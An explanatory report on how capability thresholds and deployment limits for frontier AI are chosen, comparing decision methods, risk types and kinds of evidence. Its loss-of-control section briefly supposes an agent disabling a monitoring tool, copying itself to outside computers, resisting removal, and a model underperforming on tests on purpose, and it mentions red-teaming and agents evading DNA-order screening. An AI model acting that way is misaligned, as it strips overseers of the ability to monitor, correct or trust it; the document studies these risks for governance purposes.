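# Choosing decision methods for setting AI capability thresholds and deployment limits

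## What a threshold decides, and the methods for setting one

Before an AI developer releases a new model, it tests what the model can do and decides who may use it: the public, a few vetted customers, or nobody outside the company. The developers of the most advanced systems tie that decision to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, chosen beforehand, at which a model needs extra safeguards or a restricted release. People have to choose those levels and judge whether a particular model has reached one, and test results inform both decisions but do not settle them.

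For example, evaluators test hacking ability by having an AI agent attempt a 32-step attack on a practice corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten. No model from before 2026 had ever completed it. If a developer's unreleased model scored six out of ten, that would show that the model can string together the many steps of an intrusion. It would not show how many criminals would use the model, how well real companies' defences would hold or how much damage would result, and no score can determine how much damage is too much.

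### The kinds of threshold

A threshold marks a point on a sliding scale so that people know when to act. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on discussions convened by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, compares it to the number of hot days that make a heatwave. AI thresholds differ mainly in what they measure.

A compute threshold is a limit on the computation used to train a model. Developers can measure this easily and forecast it early, but it is a poor measure of danger. Better algorithms may produce a risky model below the limit, and many models above it may be harmless. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, therefore recommends in its *Issue Brief* that compute serve at most as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

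Capability thresholds concern what the model can do. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Most company frameworks are based on thresholds of this kind, because a developer can test for an ability more easily than estimate a risk.

A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. Older industries have such thresholds. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). AI developers have no comparable accident record from which to calculate such a rate. Two US state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, define catastrophic risk by the size of the harm (death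 or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage) but don't specify a probability.

The hacking case shows how the three connect. A company trains a model with more computation than the compute threshold allows without scrutiny, so the model goes to testing. On the practice range it completes whole attacks, which puts it over a capability threshold. The reason for having a capability threshold at that point is the risk behind it. Anterola and colleagues express that risk as expected harm per year, which for each type of attack is

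attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The model's contribution is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, succeed in 5% of them and do $2 million of damage with each success, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. A model that raised their success rate to 15% would add $200 million a year. The formula does not determine whether that increase is tolerable.

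A threshold seldom settles whether a model is acceptable to deploy, because the same model can be unacceptable as a free download but acceptable when only a few customers can use it. Anterola and colleagues account for this in their formula by multiplying the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 when anyone can use the model through the developer's public interface. The factor is lower when only vetted customers have access. It can rise above 1 when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since anyone can then copy it and remove its safeguards. In the invented example, access rules that cut exposure to a tenth would reduce the added harm to $20 million. Under the paper's own central estimate, exposure would have to fall much further, to about 1.5% of the public level, to keep the added harm under $1 billion a year. That percentage is only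 an illustration, because Anterola and colleagues chose the exposure factors without measurements, but the general reasoning doesn't depend on it.

A deployment limit is a rule on who may use a model, what they may use it for, or whether it is released at all. Ziosi and colleagues find that some companies treat a threshold as the point at which they will withhold a model or stop developing it, while others set a series of thresholds, each requiring a particular set of safeguards.

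*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a red line as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of mitigations, but notes that no definition is universally accepted. Beth Barnes of the model-testing organisation METR used the term more loosely in a UK Government press release of May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. She welcomed "red lines" beyond which AI development would be too dangerous "without adequate mitigation". Under the survey's definition, those are capability thresholds. The difference matters in a negotiation, because a company that accepts a red line in Barnes's sense may still build the system once it can show adequate safeguards.

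### How thresholds came into use

Thresholds began as company policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year, and Google DeepMind followed with the Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), all three companies name the ways a model could contribute to catastrophe, commit to checking whether their models are approaching the relevant capabilities, and prescribe protections for when they do.

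On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which turned this practice into a general, though voluntary, promise. Under the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company should set out the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation can keep the risk below the thresholds, the signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

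The commitments don't specify how a company should work out what is intolerable, or who should make the final decision. A company must explain how it decided on its thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations. It should also take input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate". It may define the thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people will use the model, or something else. Governments at the same summit agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In July 2026, however, Anterola and colleagues still found company thresholds that differed substantially and came with little justification.

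In the autumn of 2024, Schuett and colleagues put 98 statements about thresholds to 166 specialists. The respondents generally agreed that thresholds need a justification and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone, but they reached no consensus on what would justify a specific threshold. Companies' published safety frameworks are weakest on the same question. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company will tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that an outsider could check. The scores rate only what companies have written down, which is all an outsider has to go by, and a company may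 well do more in practice than its document promises.

### Five ways to decide

Regulators in other fields have long faced the same kind of question and have used five broad methods to answer it.

Deciding by **empirical evidence** means using tests, trials and records of past incidents to determine the answer. For example, a road-safety agency crashes a car into a barrier and measures the forces on the dummy.

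**Expert judgement** is used when nobody can run the decisive test. For example, an engineer inspects an ageing bridge and sets a weight limit for lorries without loading the bridge until it collapses.

With **consensus**, a group revises a text until no member maintains a serious objection. Committees write technical standards for plugs and ladders this way.

**Comparison with a reference level** starts from a risk that people already accept. For example, under a European transport rule cited by Ziosi and colleagues, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), a new system may pose no more risk than the state of the art.

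**Political choice** leaves the limit to public officials who can be removed from office. Legislators in London and Edinburgh can read the same studies of alcohol and road accidents, yet the limit for drivers is 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood in England and 50 in Scotland.

In practice, people combine these methods. A crash test measures the forces on a dummy, but someone must still decide what counts as a pass. Releasing an AI model likewise involves several distinct judgements, such as what harm is tolerable and whether the safeguards work, and a method that suits one may be useless for another.

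The word "benchmarking" is confusing here because people in the field use it for two unrelated activities. One is the comparison just described, in which a company measures its model's risk against a risk that somebody has already accepted, such as that of a competitor's product. The other is running a capability test, a set of tasks that measures what a model can do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses "benchmark" both for sets of hacking tasks and for the $1 billion figure in California's law. A sentence such as "we benchmarked the model and found the risk acceptable" could therefore mean that the model failed at dangerous tasks, which would be evidence about the model. It could also mean that the model succeeded at them about as often as a rival's model already on sale, in which case the company would be deciding to accept whatever risk the rival had accepted.

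### One result, several verdicts

The table applies five rules to the developer's score of six completed attacks out of ten. Three come from the company policies that Anterola and colleagues compare (OpenAI's of April 2025, Google DeepMind's of September 2025 and Anthropic's of February 2026). The other two are the researchers' own proposal and a simple comparison with rivals. The table does not cover how companies have interpreted their own rules in real cases.

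| Rule | What the rule asks | Verdict on a model with six completions in ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | Can the model automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities? | Probably crossed, if the practice range counts as a hardened target |
| Google DeepMind | Does the model give enough uplift to add expected harm "at severe scale"? | Open: it depends on who will have access and what they would do |
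| Anthropic | The policy has no threshold for hacking | The policy requires nothing |
| Proposal by Anterola and colleagues | Is the rate of completed attacks distinguishable from zero? | Crossed: extra safeguards |
| Comparison with rivals | Does the model add risk beyond that of models already available? | Not crossed, if an equally able model is on the market |

In Google DeepMind's rule, uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with working without it. OpenAI's rule makes no such comparison, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that the same capability can meet OpenAI's "High" level without triggering Google DeepMind's threshold. This can happen even if both companies read the evidence correctly.

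The comparison with rivals is the most permissive rule in the table, because once one company releases a dangerous model, the others may release equally dangerous ones. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that most company frameworks judge a new model against AI that is already available, and warns that this can gradually make intolerable risks look normal.

Small details of a rule can matter as much as its type. Anterola and colleagues do not want one lucky run to trigger safeguards, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But they use the Clopper–Pearson interval, whose lower end is above zero as soon as the model succeeds once (about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts), so one lucky run can still trigger safeguards. If they had required the lower end to exceed 5%, Mythos Preview, with six completions,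 would have crossed the threshold (its lower end is about 26%), and GPT-5.5, with two, would not have (about 3%). The test data give no reason to choose zero over 5%. The choice determines whether GPT-5.5 crosses the threshold, and it depends on whether missing a dangerous model seems worse than holding back a harmless one.

Stelling and colleagues report that companies' frameworks tend to leave unclear who has the final decision or a veto, and that most companies hedge their largest commitments, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider". Legislators have meanwhile begun to rely on these frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, but the law does not make clear what counts as a violation or set a minimum standard for all frameworks. Two companies could therefore release equally capable models,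 and only the one with the stricter threshold would risk a fine.

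## Dividing the threshold question and matching a method to each part

Arguments about an AI threshold often mix up what a model can do, what criminals would do with it, and how much harm is acceptable. A security expert may then defend a forecast of criminal use to a critic who is objecting to the level of harm being accepted. Separating these questions shows which disagreements more testing could settle.

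### Five judgements

Consider again the developer whose unreleased model completed six of ten practice attacks.

The tolerability judgement decides what harm, at what likelihood, is too much. In the earlier invented example, an unrestricted release would add $200 million of damage a year. Two people who accept that figure can still disagree about whether the damage is tolerable. One may accept it in exchange for better software, while the other objects because hospitals will be among the victims. More data won't settle their dispute, which is mainly about values. Political choice suits this judgement best, because the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it and can at least vote out the officials who accepted it for them. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo on a meeting of specialists at Oxford, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that the public and governments should decide how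 much risk society accepts. They observe that companies make this choice for now, because regulators haven't, and that competition tempts companies to cut corners. Surveys of the people affected can inform the officials' decision but can't replace it.

The harm-pathway judgement is an estimate of which capability, in whose hands, would cause the harm. A company that sets its hacking threshold at the completion of whole attacks assumes that criminals can already find single weaknesses but mostly fail at combining them. If criminals struggle to find the weaknesses, a model could do great damage without crossing the threshold. The estimate is a forecast of how people will behave with a tool they don't yet have, so nobody can test it directly and it has to rely on expert judgement. No single group of experts knows enough. Security engineers understand how attacks work, but Caputo and colleagues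 think governments may be better placed than AI companies to survey malicious groups and estimate what they could do.

The capability judgement is about whether a particular model can do a given task. This is mostly a matter of fact, so it suits empirical testing, in which evaluators set tasks and count the successes. A poor score is weaker evidence than a good one, though, because the evaluators may have missed the prompts or tools that bring out the model's full ability. Experts still have to judge whether the evaluators tried hard enough. Caputo and colleagues warn that capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. They want developers to forecast a model's abilities before training, then test it at intervals during training and again afterwards. They also want developers and regulators to re-examine released models when someone finds a way to make old models more capable.

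The safeguard judgement is about whether the protections reduce the risk enough. The developer can measure part of this by hiring attackers to try to trick the model into helping them and counting how often they succeed. But real attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale and can share what works, while a hired team may have only a few weeks. Predicting how far real attackers will get therefore takes expert judgement, preferably from people who didn't build the safeguards. The tolerability judgement determines what counts as enough. Caputo and colleagues noted in June 2025 that attackers could remove or get around existing safeguards, and concluded that an extremely capable model might be unacceptable whatever protections the developer added.

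Someone must then decide whether to release, restrict, delay or stop the model. This is mainly a choice about values, because it weighs benefits against harms, which often fall on different people. Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, proposed that a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Suppose the hacking model would save software companies $500 million a year and add $200 million of losses, mostly at hospitals. A cost–benefit analysis that sums everyone's gains and losses would favour release by $300 million, but the model would fail Fischhoff's test unless the hospitals also gained from it or received compensation. He concedes that nobody can interview every citizen about every technology, so regulators would have to work from general evidence about the trade-offs people accept. A technology that failed the test would not be banned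 automatically, but its makers would have to offer the losers a better deal or show why it deserved an exemption.

Caputo and colleagues also think benefits should count, but they consider them even harder to measure than risks and would focus on harm until measurement improves. Benefits influence the decision anyway, though, because a company's managers know what a launch is worth to them. A rough written estimate of the benefits would at least give outsiders something to criticise.

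| Judgement | In the hacking case | Turns mainly on | Method that suits it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerability | Is another $200 million of damage a year too much? | Value | Political choice | People exposed to the risk can hold officials to account |
| Harm-pathway | Would criminals with this capability cause that damage? | Forecast | Expert judgement, informed by past incidents | Nobody can observe the answer before release |
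| Capability | Can this model complete whole attacks? | Fact | Empirical evidence | Evaluators can repeat the tasks and count successes |
| Safeguard | Do refusals and access rules cut the damage enough? | Fact and forecast | Empirical evidence, then expert judgement | Testers can attack the safeguards now, but real attackers will adapt |
| Release decision | Release, restrict, delay or stop? | Value, given the other answers | Political choice of the limits, with a named executive deciding within them | Those who gain are often not those who bear the risk |

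Consensus and comparison with a reference level have supporting roles. Consensus suits questions of procedure because evaluators and companies benefit from running a test the same way. It works less well for setting the limit, since a company that would lose sales under a strict limit can refuse to agree. Comparison helps officials check whether a proposed limit is consistent with risks they already accept, though it can also repeat past mistakes.

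Officials and experts can and should judge tolerability and harm pathways before a model exists, because a company that decides what is tolerable after seeing the model's score will be tempted to call that score tolerable. Each judgement also needs its own care, since evaluators can measure a capability very precisely even when it is the wrong one to measure.

### General rules for choosing a method

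Fitting the method to the problem is a much older idea than AI thresholds. In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980) compared three families of method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In professional judgement, technical experts devise the solution. "Bootstrapping" uses past decisions to guide new ones, which makes it a form of comparison with a reference level. In formal analysis, analysts model the problem and calculate the best decision, for example by adding up costs and benefits.

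They rated each family on seven criteria:

- comprehensiveness
- logical soundness
- practicality
- openness to evaluation
- political acceptability
- institutional compatibility, or how well the method fits existing agencies and laws
- conduciveness to learning, or whether people can use it to improve later decisions

None of the families proved fully reliable, because each covers some features of a problem and neglects others. For AI thresholds, the criteria can conflict. A panel of biosecurity experts is practical because it can meet on short notice, but outsiders can't evaluate advice that the panel has to keep secret. A formal analysis states its assumptions in writing, where critics can find them, but analysts can reason soundly from bad guesses and be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Precedent takes little work to apply and is familiar to regulators, but a new technology has little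 of it.

Fischhoff and colleagues therefore advised decision-makers to combine methods and perspectives, focus on avoiding the mistakes typical of each discipline, and repeat an analysis once critics have found its faults. They also rejected the search for a single number that expresses acceptable risk, because people choose between options, and whether a risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives.

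In 1959, James Thompson and Arthur Tuden proposed a simpler rule based on whether the people deciding agree about what they want and about what causes what. According to MDWiki's *James D. Thompson*, a decision is "computational" when both are clear and requires "judgment" when people know what they want but are uncertain about the causes. The other two methods are compromise and inspiration.

| | They agree on the goal | They disagree on the goal |
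|---|---|---|
| They agree on causes | Computation: work out the answer | Compromise: bargain |
| They disagree on causes | Judgement: let informed colleagues vote | Inspiration: rely on a leader or a new idea |

In a 2002 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn chose methods according to what makes a risk difficult. They recommended scientific assessment for complex risks, which have many interacting causes that specialists struggle to trace. For uncertain risks, where even specialists can't give reliable probabilities, they recommended precaution, which means containing the possible damage, keeping decisions reversible and watching for surprises. A risk is ambiguous if people interpret the same facts differently or disagree about what is at stake, and the people affected then need to talk it through. Later work keeps much of this scheme. *Precautionary Approach*, a paper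 listed by the Research Institute for Sustainability in Potsdam, separates risk-based approaches, such as numerical thresholds, from risk reductions that follow from the precautionary principle.

An invented case shows where the rules differ. A developer's new model gives laboratory scientists expert advice on why their virus cultures fail. The developer asks twelve biosecurity specialists whether this advice would let a novice produce a dangerous virus. Seven think it would help very little, and five think it would help a lot.

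All twelve want to prevent an epidemic and disagree only about causes, so under Thompson and Tuden's rule the company would let the majority decide and release the model. Under Klinke and Renn's rule, however, a nearly even split among specialists is a sign of uncertainty, which calls for precaution. The company might offer the model to vetted laboratories first and keep the weights private, since it couldn't take them back after publishing them.

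A company following Fischhoff and colleagues would examine the procedure before acting on the vote, asking who picked the twelve and whether an outsider can check their reasoning. It would add a formal analysis and look at precedents, such as the virology textbooks that anyone can buy. It would also look for options beyond releasing the model or withholding it, because Fischhoff and colleagues found that the way people define a problem often controls the outcome. One such option is a version without the virology advice, which might keep most of the benefit.

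The choice between a vote and precaution depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A simple majority vote gives no extra weight to the worse of the two possible mistakes. If an epidemic would be a thousand times worse than a delayed product, five worried specialists out of twelve are more than enough reason for caution. For a minor question, such as which of two laboratory tasks is more realistic, a vote is quick and does little harm.

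Now suppose that vaccine researchers object to the restriction because it will slow their work and cost lives. The dispute is now about values as well as causes. Under Thompson and Tuden's rule, the company would have to rely on inspiration, which is little practical help. Under Klinke and Renn's rule, it would bring the vaccine researchers and other affected groups into the discussion. Fischhoff and colleagues' approach changes least, because it already treats values as part of every such problem.

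Klinke and Renn's rule also has a weakness, because one risk can present every kind of difficulty at once. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) describes systemic risks, which can spread far beyond the area where they begin, as highly complex, uncertain and ambiguous. Biological misuse of AI fits that description, so a company that classified the whole risk would receive all of the scheme's recommendations together. It would get clearer answers by classifying one judgement at a time. Whether the model gives correct virology advice is at worst a complex question, and scientists can check. Whether novices could act on the advice is uncertain. The question of how much delay to vaccine research to accept for a lower risk of an epidemic is ambiguous, and virologists have no special authority on it.

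### How the match changes with the kind of risk

Some risks are far easier to quantify than others, and the best method depends partly on how easily the risk can be quantified. Caputo and colleagues recommend an order of preference. Their first choice, where the data allow, is for developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm and sort models into tiers based on those estimates. For example, a model with a 1% chance of causing serious harm might fall in an acceptable tier, and one with a 5% chance in an unacceptable tier.

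Where the margin of error is too large for numbers, the memo proposes using scenarios, with developers describing a set of representative disasters in advance. A model that could fully cause one of these disasters belongs in the top tier, and partial versions of the disaster define the lower tiers. Thresholds based on capabilities alone are a last resort, for risks that neither numbers nor scenarios can handle. The memo doesn't specify how large an error is too large, so a developer could choose whichever approach is most lenient for its model.

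**Cyber misuse.** Caputo and colleagues considered cybersecurity a good candidate for quantitative methods. Specialists have managed the risk for decades, so there is a baseline against which to measure AI's contribution, and victims report many attacks. They also predicted that minor harms would come before major ones, because AI would exploit weak systems before it could break into well-defended ones.

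Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, give reasons to doubt parts of this. They consider Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, the most mature earlier attempt to quantify cyber risk. Analysts who use it estimate ranges for how often attackers will try, how vulnerable the target is and how large the losses would be. A computer repeatedly draws random values from those ranges and combines them to produce a distribution of likely losses. But the designers of FAIR and similar methods had in mind human attackers, whose abilities change slowly. Jackson and colleagues find that these methods don't account for AI systems that attack autonomously, and that analysts can't use them to model rapid changes in capability or to trace how a particular AI capability makes a particular attack possible.

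Some FAIR-style models also treat factors as independent when they aren't, and an invented example shows how much this can matter. An attack has three stages. Half of all companies have weak defences, and an attacker passes each stage there with a probability of 90%. The other half have strong defences, and the probability is 10%. The average for each stage is 50%, so an analyst who treats the stages as independent calculates

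0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%.

But an attacker who passes the first stage is probably inside a weakly defended company and will probably pass the others too. The correct figure is

½ × 0.9³ + ½ × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%,

nearly three times as high. Analysts can avoid this error with a Bayesian network, a model in which the chance of each event depends on related events. They then have to estimate many more probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

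The prediction that small harms will give early warning also looks weaker than it did in 2025, because models suddenly began to complete the 32-step practice attack. Success on a practice range doesn't disprove the prediction, but it suggests that abilities can grow faster than incident reports accumulate. If so, last year's reports may not reflect what current models can do.

The Oxford view of cyber is therefore partly right. Attempts, break-ins and losses are still easier to count than their equivalents in biological misuse or loss of control, so cyber remains the area best suited to numerical estimates. In 2026 those estimates are more useful for comparing options, such as public release and vetted access, than for proving that a model's risk is below a fixed limit. The memo's safety buffers partly address this problem by adding a margin that grows with the measurement error and the severity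 of the tier. If the limit were $1 billion of added damage a year and estimates could be too low by a factor of five, the developer would have to act once its estimate reached $200 million.

For biological attacks, the frequency of attempts is the hardest part of the risk to estimate. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a success would kill 100,000 people. With one attempt every ten years, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, and with one attempt a century it is 10. If a trial showed that a model doubles the chance of success, the model would add either 100 expected deaths a year or 10, depending on how often people try. The trial doesn't measure that frequency, and past attacks are too rare to give a reliable estimate.

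Scenarios are a better basis here, with numbers for the parts researchers can measure. Experts describe how an attack would unfold and which steps stop most people, and evaluators measure the model's uplift on those steps. A company can then set its threshold at substantial uplift on one of those steps without claiming to know the annual death toll. Officials still have to decide how cautious to be when no one knows how often attacks would occur.

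**Loss of control** is the risk that an AI system pursues goals or takes actions that its designers and users did not intend. Caputo and colleagues find its severity hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary widely. The usual engineering methods don't transfer easily. In nuclear power, analysts list the ways a plant can fail and calculate the probability of each combination, which assumes they can name most of the failures in advance. Jackson and colleagues consider this approach a poor fit for language models, which work in open-ended settings, reason in ways outsiders can't inspect and can make errors that are hard to notice.

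A method adapted by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues falls between numerical estimates and narrative scenarios. Assessors work forwards from what a system can do and backwards from the harms they fear, looking for paths that connect the two. They assign each risk to a band instead of giving an exact probability, and write down their assumptions so that others can challenge them. Scenario tiers could work in the same way. An agent that disables a monitoring tool during a test might belong in a middle tier, and one that could copy itself to outside computers and resist removal in the top tier. Capability tests are less dependable for these risks than for misuse, because a model with goals of its own might perform badly on purpose. Expert judgement and precaution therefore carry more weight.

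**Harm to rights.** Caputo and colleagues regard damage to fundamental rights as inherently qualitative. Someone could count the people an AI system wrongly refuses a loan or places under surveillance, but the count wouldn't determine how serious the wrong is. A court may protect one person's right even when thousands would benefit from violating it. Legislators and courts are better suited than risk analysts to decide which harms to rights are unacceptable, and scenarios can help them see what a system might do.

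Capability thresholds help only a little here, because a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one. A deployment limit that forbids particular uses fits the problem better. For the worst uses, lawmakers may prefer a red line. Jackson and colleagues trace that idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which were based on the view that some risks are intolerable at any level.

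The kind of risk also affects how regulators deal with safeguards. If the risk can be estimated reliably, a regulator can set what Caputo and colleagues call a risk budget and let each company find the cheapest way to stay within it. Otherwise, the regulator may do better to require specific protections, such as security against the theft of a model's weights, whatever they cost. Caputo and colleagues think such requirements may be preferable while the science of safeguards is immature and where regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

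### The objection that facts and values don't separate

This division assumes that people can tell questions of fact from questions of value. Fischhoff and colleagues warned that separating the two cleanly is often impossible, however sincerely people try. People's beliefs about a hazard shape what they want done about it, and their values influence which facts they look for and how they interpret them.

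The National Academies' *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process*, a chapter of a report on improving US risk decisions, traces value judgements back to when someone states the problem. For example, Pennsylvania's environmental agency proposed to assess the extra health risk from a new soil-treatment plant in Chester, a largely poor and African American city that already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator. Community representatives objected that the city already bore more than its share of pollution, and the regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency then agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole. Even an accurate estimate of the new plant's extra risk might not have addressed the residents' concern about the city's total pollution.

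AI developers also tend to assess one model at a time, but Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all companies collectively. If ten developers each kept their model's annual damage just under the $1 billion limit, the total could approach $10 billion. Testing cannot settle whether the limit should apply to each model or to the whole industry.

Stating the problem too narrowly can also hide options. In the early 1990s, Californians argued about the health risks of spraying malathion, an insecticide, against the Mediterranean fruit fly. The state assumed that the flies had recently arrived and that spraying would eradicate them. Critics replied that the flies were already breeding in California, so spraying could not work as claimed and biological control deserved consideration. Better estimates of the health risk would not have resolved that dispute. Similarly,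 an AI company that studies only whether a model is safe enough for public release may overlook the option of releasing it only to vetted users.

Even the capability judgement contains values, as the earlier choice between cut-offs of zero and 5% for GPT-5.5 showed.

Fischhoff and colleagues went further and called the choice of method itself "a political decision". Every method favours some interests. Relying on experts gives power to whoever selects them, which in AI is often the developer. Comparing a model with products already on sale favours the companies that released first. A legislature answers to voters, but a model's users and victims may live in other countries. The five-part table above is also political by this argument, since assigning a question to evaluators excludes everyone else from deciding it.

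One reply comes from Fischhoff and colleagues themselves, who found that debates become much clearer when participants are committed to separating facts from values, even if they only partly succeed. Evaluators can report that GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, give the confidence interval and leave the cut-off to officials. They will still have made smaller value choices, such as which tasks to set and how long to keep trying, but they can list those choices for others to question. A company could misuse this division by calling a decision technical to keep it in-house. Requiring the company to state who made each judgement, and on what grounds, would make this harder.

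In reply, the National Academies recommend involving the people affected in the analysis from the start, so that they help define the problem and choose which harms and options the analysts study. This takes time, and a developer that releases a model every few months can't hold a public inquiry for each one. But a society's view of what is tolerable probably changes more slowly than the models do. Public deliberation could therefore focus on what is tolerable and on the main assumptions about harm pathways, with a review every year or two, while evaluators judge each new model under the agreed rules. This arrangement would fail if a model created a kind of harm that nobody had discussed, so evaluators would need the authority to reopen the deliberation.

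In 1994, Fischhoff proposed a more modest role for analysis, which was to create a presumption that people could dispute. He warned that experts who offer analysis as a substitute for an acceptable political process will make the conflict worse. On this view, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold has to be good enough to shift the burden of proof, even if it is not perfectly objective. A company that wants to release the model must then explain why it should be allowed to.

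None of these replies makes the choice of method neutral, so the question of who should choose it remains. Fischhoff and colleagues recommended that decision-making fit existing democratic institutions and involve the public and its representatives. Under the Seoul commitments, by contrast, each AI company chooses its own method and only has to explain it.

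## Using test results, trials and incidents as evidence

Whichever decision method a company chooses, it needs evidence about what its model can do and what people could do with it. The table lists the five main kinds of evidence, starting with the one furthest from actual harm.

| Evidence | How it works | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Evaluators set the model tasks and count its successes | Whether the model can do those tasks | Whether a person could use its answers |
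| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to get dangerous help out of the model | Whether its safeguards can fail | Whether the help adds anything to a search engine |
| Uplift trial | Researchers compare people who have the model with people who don't | How much the model improves results on a safer stand-in task | Whether the same holds for the dangerous task or for more skilled people |
| Attack range | The model attacks a practice network | Whether it can carry an attack through to the end | Whether it could beat real defences |
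| Real incident | Investigators reconstruct what happened | Whether the harm can occur outside a test | How often it will occur, and whether the model made the difference |

### Capability tests and red-teaming

By 2025, models were scoring very well on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Newer tests have models do practical work on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three tasks: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing DNA fragments, and getting past the screening meant to catch dangerous DNA orders. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. The researchers then ran scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high on a real laboratory robot, which assembled DNA with the expected sequences.

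Such results show that a model can do parts of a biologist's job. They are weaker evidence about what a novice could do with the model, because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong.

In red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, and a single success proves that the safeguards can fail. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) points out that the exercise ends as soon as harmful text appears, so it doesn't show whether a person could have acted on it. Red-teamers also rarely check what the same person could have found with a search engine. A refusal is only weak evidence that the safeguards work. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at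 rates of 5–20%.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift trial measures how much a model adds to what people could do without it, which red-teaming does not measure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

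Participants received four hours of training in using AI models but none in laboratory technique. They were told what to produce and had to work out the method themselves, choosing materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group had produced them.

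The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups is wide (0.24 to 2.62). The data are consistent with AI models either greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

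Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. When the actual rates were far lower, they pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI access multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through the procedures. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner.

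The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without a model and researchers want to know whether the model raises that to 10%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the increase if it is real. The standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430.

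The first bracket contains the standard values for the false-alarm risk and the chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much results vary by luck, and the last is the difference the researchers hope to see. The researchers would need about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues had.

A larger effect is much easier to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning trials around the smallest uplift that would cause concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. They also want a 95% chance of detection, because missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. With that target, the same formula gives about 77 people per group for an increase from 5% to 25%, almost exactly the size of the trial.

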